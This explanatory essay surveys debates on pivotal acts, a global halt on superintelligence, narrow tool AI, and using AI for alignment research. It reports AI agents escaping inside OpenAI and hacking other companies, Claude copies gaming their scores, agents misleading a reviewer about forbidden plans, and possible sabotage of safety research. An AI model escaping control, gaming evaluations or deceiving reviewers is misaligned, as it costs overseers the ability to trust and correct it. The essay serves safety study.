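Andrew Critch, an AI researcher, objected to pivotal acts two months before the 2022 list. In *“Pivotal Act” Intentions* (2022) he accepted that unsafe AGI could cause human extinction, and that some project will probably build it eventually if the world lets every project continue. He rejected the conclusion that the first group with safe AGI should use it to destroy everyone else's hardware. He argued that a company will probably develop other surprising abilities before AGI, and that it can show these to influential outsiders who had not believed in them. The outsiders can then help regulate the technology.

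Critch also thought that even planning a forcible shutdown would do harm. A laboratory with such a plan has to hire people who will tolerate hostility toward the rest of the world. Other institutions won't want to work with it, and its own staff may distrust each other. If it obtains a powerful AI, it will feel pressure to act before its rivals can defend themselves. The rivals, fearing an attack, will race harder and take more risks. Christiano adds that a laboratory strong enough to restrict the world's computers could also dictate a new world order, so states would rightly see it as a threat to their existence.

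These are good reasons for a laboratory not to plan to "burn all GPUs". They matter less when the act is used only to measure usefulness, because an act can be terrible to plan and still be the minimum that would work. Critch himself wants humanity to have ways of disabling AI hardware in an emergency, but not under the control of AI developers.

His follow-up, *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* (2022), comes closer to challenging this measure of usefulness. He quotes Yudkowsky's statement that no pivotal weak act exists and calls it correct, but he draws nearly the opposite lesson, that many actors should share the work because a single actor would need enormous and dangerous power to do it alone. His example is an "immune system" for the internet, with much better security everywhere and devices that emit electromagnetic pulses to disable computers running rogue AI. Different states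 and companies could each design, build or install part of it.

Yudkowsky commented that this sounds less frightening only because it is vague. He asked whether "way more secure" meant that superhuman AGIs had rewritten all the software, who would control the pulse devices, and what would happen to countries that refused to let anyone monitor their computers. He said he had chosen "burn all GPUs" to be frank about how scary such measures are. His question about the software matters most here, because a shared project that relies on superhuman AGI at one stage still has to make that AGI safe. His other questions show that the measures would still be frightening if governments divided the work, but many frightening policies need no advanced AI.

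Another commenter objected that Critch was assuming outsiders would listen. The commenter argued that people usually consider unilateral action because they expect to fail at persuading the United Nations, and that "humanity should do X" is not a plan. Events in 2026 provided some demonstrations, though not the orderly ones Critch had in mind. Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien (2026) recount in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer* that AI agents broke loose inside OpenAI in May, reached the internet, and were hacking other companies by July. Governments have not responded with a worldwide halt. This doesn't rule out lesser regulation, but it is some evidence that alarming behavior alone won't produce the measures Yudkowsky considers necessary.

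### A halt without strong AI

Yudkowsky wrote in 2022 that people can't "just decide not to build AGI". MIRI now asks governments to make that decision. *The Problem*, which he reviewed and MIRI presents as a thorough account of its position, calls for a worldwide ban on developing artificial superintelligence until people know how to align it. As a first step, governments would create an "off switch" by tracking the relevant hardware, confining advanced AI work to a limited number of monitored sites, and agreeing on who can order a shutdown and how. MIRI says rules in the United States and a few allied countries would not be enough.

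This is less of a reversal than it sounds, because the 2022 list already allowed that restraint could lift the time limit if it stopped hardware and software progress across the whole Earth. MIRI is asking for something close to that, so Yudkowsky's side now puts its main effort into what was then an exception. Christiano had argued for something similar in 2022. He thought that winning restrictions on computing power by ordinary political means would be an unusual success, but he gave it much better odds than Yudkowsky gave humanity's survival.

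Whether a halt would be pivotal depends on what happens while it lasts. Arbital's older list counted preventing hostile superintelligence as pivotal even if the prevention was temporary, but treated a world government that closely monitored dangerous technologies as a borderline case. A halt during which nobody learned anything useful would only have delayed the danger. MIRI thinks that solving alignment could easily take several generations of researchers. As Carlsmith understands it, MIRI's leadership believes roughly that unenhanced people can't make enough progress on alignment, so the world needs a long pause while it develops ways to enhance human abilities, such as biological interventions or connections between brains and computers. Both the halt and the enhancement would count as pivotal if they succeeded, and neither obviously needs a strong AI.

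Even a successful halt would not refute Yudkowsky's claim about pivotal weak acts, because he defined them as things that people can't already do and have to wait for AI to do, which excludes anything governments could do today. But a halt would remove the need for the first groups with AGI to perform a pivotal act themselves. It would also weaken the charge of uselessness, because the same AI would have to do much less to count as useful. If a treaty kept the rivals in check, a harmless AI wouldn't have to, and people could judge a system that designs vaccines by how well its vaccines work.

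Modest AI might also help governments reach or enforce a halt that they couldn't quite manage alone. Carlsmith suggests monitoring built into chips, trustworthy inspections that protect privacy, and AI negotiators that find deals acceptable to both sides. If one of these tools made a treaty work that would otherwise have failed, it would come very close to being the pivotal weak act that Yudkowsky says doesn't exist. He could answer that governments lack the will rather than the tools. MIRI warns that even clear evidence of danger might not produce the will to halt, and that AI will become harder to give up as economies come to depend on it.

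Carlsmith (2026), who works at Anthropic but writes for himself, examines the practical difficulties in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*. Advanced AI needs large amounts of computing power from a very specific supply chain, which gives governments something to control. Algorithms are much harder to police. If a secret project has 1% of the computing power it needs for a dangerous AI, and better algorithms halve the requirement every year, the project will have enough in less than seven years without buying another chip. These numbers are illustrative, but they show why controlling hardware alone may not work for the generations that MIRI thinks researchers might need.

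Carlsmith also worries about how an international regime would approve new systems once they are safe. Its members would need some way to evaluate them, probably without trusting each other, and that may mean sharing secret algorithms. Many versions of such a regime would concentrate power over AI in a few hands, and a badly designed one could give authoritarian states an advantage. He still thinks the case for at least building the ability to restrain AI development is quite strong. His concern about concentrated power resembles Critch and Christiano's concern about a laboratory with a pivotal plan, although governments can negotiate a treaty's terms before it binds them.

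## Narrow AI and AI-assisted safety research

A treaty would make harmless AI more valuable, but some researchers think such AI could be extremely useful even without one. They want developers to build systems with great skill or knowledge but no goals of their own. Others accept that companies will build general-purpose agents, and hope to use them for safety research while the agents are strong enough to help but too weak to take over. Both groups think the usefulness floor can lie below the safety ceiling.

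### Intelligence without an agent

The engineer Eric Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) describes general intelligence as a growing collection of services, such as translation, engineering design and medical research, rather than as a single machine that can learn and do everything. One of these services would be developing new services. Together they could do whatever people wanted from an AGI, but no single system would have to be one. Drexler argued that even AI research divides up in this way, since designing chips and building benchmarks are separate jobs and neither requires universal competence.

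Drexler separates learning from competence. If a drug stopped an expert from forming long-term memories, she could still solve hard problems in her field. Developers can likewise train a system, freeze it, test it at length and release a copy that no longer learns. His main example is a translation system, which might know a great deal about psychology, history and chemistry, because all of it helps with difficult texts, and still do nothing but translate. If developers optimized it for both quality and efficiency, he expects it would spend its computation only on translating.

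These services would be useful even by a demanding standard. Drexler thought a world well supplied with superintelligent security services could withstand dangerous agents built later, which is close to what Yudkowsky asks of a pivotal act. But Drexler also thought the services could empower criminals or make dangerous agents easier to build, and he wanted more research on when a collection of services might start to behave like an agent.

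In his essay *Keep the Future Human* (2023, last revised 2025), the physicist Anthony Aguirre relies on law as well as design. He wants humanity to "close the gates" to AGI and superintelligence. The chapter on what to build instead, *Engineering the future*, sorts AI by autonomy, generality and intelligence. AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go, is highly capable but narrow, while a small language model is general but weak. Aguirre would allow such systems, manage those that combine two of the properties much more carefully, and prohibit full AGI, which combines all three.

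He would give AI tools to biologists, chemists and physicists instead of replacing them, and have governments use AI to rewrite existing software to be verifiably secure. He admits that curing all diseases would take longer this way. As with MIRI's proposed halt, much weaker AI would count as useful, but only if the ban works. He also says that tool AI is "probably" manageable only while it stays comparable to the most advanced systems at the time he was writing, and AI has become much stronger since then.

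Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, wants to keep AI's intelligence but remove its agency. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) proposes a non-agentic "Scientist AI" that would help human researchers, including those working on AI safety, and serve as a guardrail on other people's agents. Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, a team at Bengio's nonprofit LawZero, divide agency into the means to act, goal-directedness and intelligence. They want to limit the first two while letting intelligence grow. Yudkowsky's "intelligence*capability" has no separate factor for goals, though the limit on goals most clearly distinguishes this proposal from confining an AI in a box.

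LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) summarizes a formal safety case that LawZero released in July for an AI system that estimates how probable statements are. Its developers teach it to distinguish "someone claimed X" from "X is true" so that it can learn from human writing without absorbing the writers' goals. They also never reward it for its answers' effects on the world. This addresses Yudkowsky's 2012 worry about planners that choose explanations for their effect on the user. To cause serious harm, the predictor would have to coordinate dishonesty across many answers, which its training would not encourage. LawZero concludes that, under stated conditions, the chance of training a dangerous predictor by accident is extremely small.

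The argument covers hidden goals in the predictor itself, but not deliberate misuse, honest mistakes or agents built on top of the predictor. LawZero has proposed experiments to test the argument's assumptions. Later that month, LawZero (2026) announced that the chipmaker NVIDIA had donated computing resources for training and evaluating the main components at scale. According to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*, LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027. They will estimate the probability that another AI's action could cause harm, and block the action if the risk is too high. A careless company could leave out such a guardrail, so the guardrail alone wouldn't answer Yudkowsky's point about rivals. A Scientist AI that greatly sped up safety research might do more, but nobody has built one yet.

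### Whether abilities come apart

Arbital's *Limited AGI* favors limiting an AI's powers where possible, because not running a dangerous search is safer than running it and trying to ensure that it returns the right answer. But the page warns that an AGI doesn't have separate handmade modules for thinking about cars and planes, so designers can't simply set the two abilities at different levels. Some abilities may separate cleanly, but designers would need to understand the system's internal processes to know which. They would also have to keep the AI from acquiring more knowledge and resources, because these would help with almost any task.

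Point 8 of *AGI Ruin* makes a similar claim about methods that developers find by optimization, using the example that any algorithm able to drive red cars can also drive blue ones. Narrow systems are still possible. AlphaGo plays Go better than any human and can't do anything else, because it was trained only on Go. It is harder to keep a system narrow when its task requires broad knowledge, as most of the valuable tasks in Drexler's catalog do.

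Language models are the best evidence on this point, and they count against Drexler's example. *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, an essay by the pseudonymous writer Gwern, says that the danger of agent-like behavior inside a tool seemed mostly theoretical until GPT-3, an early language model. Its developers had trained it only to predict text, but it turned out to be good at imitating agents. Similarly, a translation system that understands people well enough to translate a novel might have most of what it needs to write a manipulative letter.

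Drexler could reply that having knowledge is different from using it strategically, and GPT-3 doesn't refute that. But only AlphaGo is passively safe in Yudkowsky's sense, because it lacks dangerous abilities, while the translator is harmless because its training keeps it on one task. The same difference matters when a company adds safeguards to a general model. *Keep the Future Human* points out that people who can modify a released model can usually strip its safeguards away, which gives them access to the general abilities underneath.

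### Competition and the law

Even if a safe tool is possible, companies may prefer agents. The economic part of *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* begins with Amdahl's law, a rule from computing. If people account for a fraction *h* of the time a process takes, no improvement in the AI can make it more than 1/*h* times faster. If human overseers cause half the delay at a trading firm, the firm can at most double its speed until it removes them. People may also stop adding anything useful. In "advanced chess", where a human and a program play as a team, the human at first chose most of the moves. By about 2007, human mistakes, sometimes as trivial as clicking on the wrong square, increasingly decided games.

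Gwern also expects agents to become more intelligent than tools, because they can choose which data to learn from, how long to compute and what experiment to run next. For example, a medical trial that can stop as soon as the answer is clear may need only a fraction of the patients in a trial of fixed size. Since an agent can limit itself to giving answers, the best agent should be at least as good as the best tool.

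A tool that helps biologists make a good vaccine is worth having even if an agent could have made the vaccine in half the time. This last argument weakens the case for tools mainly because rivals can build agents, which users want, as *Aren't AIs just tools?* from *If Anyone Builds It* points out.

Drexler expected competition to be weaker where the stakes are highest. He agreed that markets and battlefields reward fast reactions, which may lead people to hand over tactical control. In strategy, speed matters less and people can evaluate the AI's advice before acting on it, so he saw little incentive to give up control. He may be right about strategy, but a company can make its own strategic decisions and still run thousands of agents to carry them out, so keeping control of strategy wouldn't prevent anyone from building such agents.

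Aguirre's *How to not build AGI*, from Keep the Future Human, proposes holding developers of highly autonomous, general and intelligent AI liable for harm even if nobody can prove they were at fault. In some cases, executives could face criminal charges. Developers could avoid this special liability by showing that a system is weak, narrow or passive, which would give them a commercial reason to build tools. He would also cap the total computation behind any AI model's output at 10^27 operations and the speed of a running system at 10^20 operations per second. Because so few companies make the necessary chips, he thinks governments could verify the caps with help from only a handful of firms.

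Gwern's essay grants that regulation can slow the adoption of agents but says the pressure to adopt them will always be there. Liability could reverse some of that pressure, since an agent's extra speed might no longer be worth the legal risk. But it would protect poorly against a catastrophe that leaves nobody to sue, and Aguirre himself says that large-scale risks ultimately need regulation instead. He also expects the caps to become harder to maintain as hardware gets cheaper. Narrow AI might therefore be safe and quite useful, but how long developers kept it narrow would depend on governments.

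### Strong enough to help, too weak to take over

The alternative is to let general AI develop and make good use of the time before it becomes too dangerous. Carlsmith calls this stage of development the "AI for AI safety sweet spot". AI in the sweet spot can radically improve people's ability to make AI safe, assess its risks and restrain its development, but it can't disempower humanity given the defenses people have put in place. People can therefore widen the sweet spot by improving those defenses, and AI can help.

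Carlsmith thinks this matters because AI will also speed up the work of making AI more capable. If safety research has to rely on human labor while AI speeds up that work, he expects AI to outgrow human control quickly unless people greatly restrain its development. He suggests that the sweet spot may be an especially good place to slow down, since AI could then do a lot of safety work in the time gained. But he adds that people have reason to distrust anyone who races toward danger while promising to slow down at the last moment.

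He doesn't claim that the world will benefit from such a zone. The zone might not exist, because AI might already be able to disempower humanity by the time it can radically improve safety. Developers might pass through the zone too fast for it to matter. Or it might last long enough, but people might fail to get the AI to use its abilities.

His three main objections to using AI for safety suggest why. The first is that people may not be able to tell good safety research from bad, so they may fail to get good research from an AI that could produce it. The second is that a power-seeking AI might sabotage safety research while working honestly on making AI more capable. The third applies the "safe but useless" charge to alignment research. An AI with enough ability and access to help might also have enough to take over, so its builders would have to align it before they could use it safely.

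In 2025, critics argued that an AI able to solve alignment would have to be an expert on what motivates AIs and would spend the equivalent of years thinking about it. They thought such an AI would almost certainly notice that its own goals differed from its makers'. Even if a suitable level of ability existed, they expected laboratories to go right past it while pursuing stronger systems.

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, replied that he wasn't relying on the AI being ignorant. He thinks people can get a lot of useful work from misaligned AIs while keeping them under control. The AIs he has in mind for taking over safety research completely are aligned and just capable enough to outdo the best human experts. He thinks these may be much easier to align than a vastly superhuman AI, and that they could then work on aligning somewhat more capable successors. They wouldn't need to share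 all human values, but they would have to pursue the intended aims reliably, even on tasks that are hard to check.

Greenblatt concedes to Yudkowsky that AIs trusted with all of the safety research could take over if they were misaligned, which puts them above the safety ceiling, but he disagrees about how hard they are to align. His critics believe that nobody knows how to give any AI specific goals, and that finding a reliable method for even a weak AI would take such deep understanding that the method would mostly work for a superintelligence too. If they are right, aligning a weaker AI is not an easier problem to start with. Greenblatt thinks it plausible that AIs at about the level of human experts won't scheme against people, at least if developers make a dedicated effort.

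This debate often treats capability as a single quantity. A commenter on Carlsmith's essay called that an obvious oversimplification, though a reasonable one in a toy model. The commenter had more doubts about the highest level of capability that a company can deploy safely, because a company that did everything right might manage a much stronger AI than a real company with ordinary coordination problems. The commenter added that companies differ and that humanity's survival depends on all of them. Carlsmith replied that he had tried more complicated versions and preferred the simple one.

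AI abilities may develop unevenly, which could make the outlook better or worse. An AI that is excellent at finding flaws in experiments but poor at long-term deception might help a great deal with little risk. Carlsmith suggests that AI might become useful for international coordination at a lower level of capability than for alignment research. He also worries that the abilities needed to automate capabilities research will arrive well before those needed for safety.

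### Alignment research by AI in 2026

Some AI systems may already be close to capable enough to radically improve safety research while still too weak to disempower humanity. The AI agents that escaped inside OpenAI in 2026 and hacked other companies did serious harm, but they came nowhere near disempowering humanity. It is less clear whether AI can radically improve safety research, though several experiments now provide relevant evidence.

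In one of them, Anthropic used a small language model to teach a larger one, as a stand-in for people supervising an AI smarter than themselves. The researchers measured how much of the performance gap each teaching method recovered:

(student's score − teacher's score) / (student's full potential − teacher's score)

A score of 0 means the student does no better than its weak teacher, and 1 means it reaches its full potential. Two human researchers spent seven days refining four known methods and reached 0.23. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then reached 0.97 after five more days (800 hours of combined work), at a cost of about $18,000. However, The Decoder reported that the gains vanished in production. Anthropic also found that the Claude copies gamed their scores in ways nobody had anticipated, and concluded that the main bottleneck was shifting from having ideas to designing good tests.

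In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), Chen, Wen and Kirchner studied ten kinds of misbehavior, including deception, flattery and obeying prompts designed to defeat a model's safety training. For each one, five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 read the literature, proposed training methods and tried them on a small open model. Each method got about 30 minutes of training on one GPU. The agents couldn't copy the behavior of a stronger AI or see the test questions.

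Chen and colleagues calculated how much of the gap to a perfect score each method closed on three to five tests, and combined the results in a geometric mean. If there were only two tests, a method that closed 80% of the gap on one and 20% on the other would score √(0.8 × 0.2), or 40%. A method that made no progress on one test would score zero, so the agents couldn't succeed by concentrating on the easiest test. For all ten problems, the leading method also improved results on a test the agents didn't know about.

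Chen and colleagues also collected ideas from 28 safety researchers, who had up to eight hours each. The AI's best method beat the best human idea on all seven problems that people worked on, after 6.4 hours on average. This comparison favors the AI, because its result was the best of roughly 150 attempts while the people could not revise their ideas. But an AI researcher cost about $4 an hour, compared with $150 for a human, so a laboratory can afford to test far more of the AI's ideas.

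A monitor detected cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In most of these, the agents resubmitted the same model hoping for a luckier score, but in eight they tried to mislead the reviewer about a forbidden plan. None of the 39 produced a method that Chen and colleagues reported as a success. They note that their agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection, so the monitor might do worse against an AI that was.

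Their last experiment comes closest to Greenblatt's proposal. Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours designing training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. After training on only about 2,400 examples, the early version scored 65% on an automated audit of the ten problems. The version Anthropic released after its full alignment training scored 72%. So a weaker AI can already do valuable alignment work on a stronger one, at least when people know what to measure. The early version had already received some alignment-related training, which made Sonnet's work easier. Nobody tested whether the improvement would survive extensive further training on other tasks.

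*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) explains why such successes may not carry over to the hardest questions. The four researchers, all at the UK's AI Security Institute, assume that the AI isn't sabotaging anything. Even so, developers can't put a powerful AI in a position to cause a catastrophe and see what it does. They have to measure other things, such as honesty in tests, and judge what the results imply. People often judge this badly, and an AI trained to win their approval will tend to make the mistakes they are least likely to notice. It may also make mistakes that no person would. For instance, when setting up an experiment, it might name a file "scheming_test.py", which would reveal to the model being studied that it is in a test.

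Bowkis and colleagues also worry about how people will combine the results. Suppose ten studies each have a 10% chance of wrongly finding a new AI safe. If their errors are independent, the chance that all ten are wrong is one in ten billion. If they all depend on one assumption that has a 10% chance of being false, they could all be wrong about one time in ten. Copies of the same AI share their training and are likely to share assumptions, so a thousand studies by them may provide much less evidence than people think. In most sciences later experiments would expose the error, but here a laboratory might deploy a misaligned AI first.
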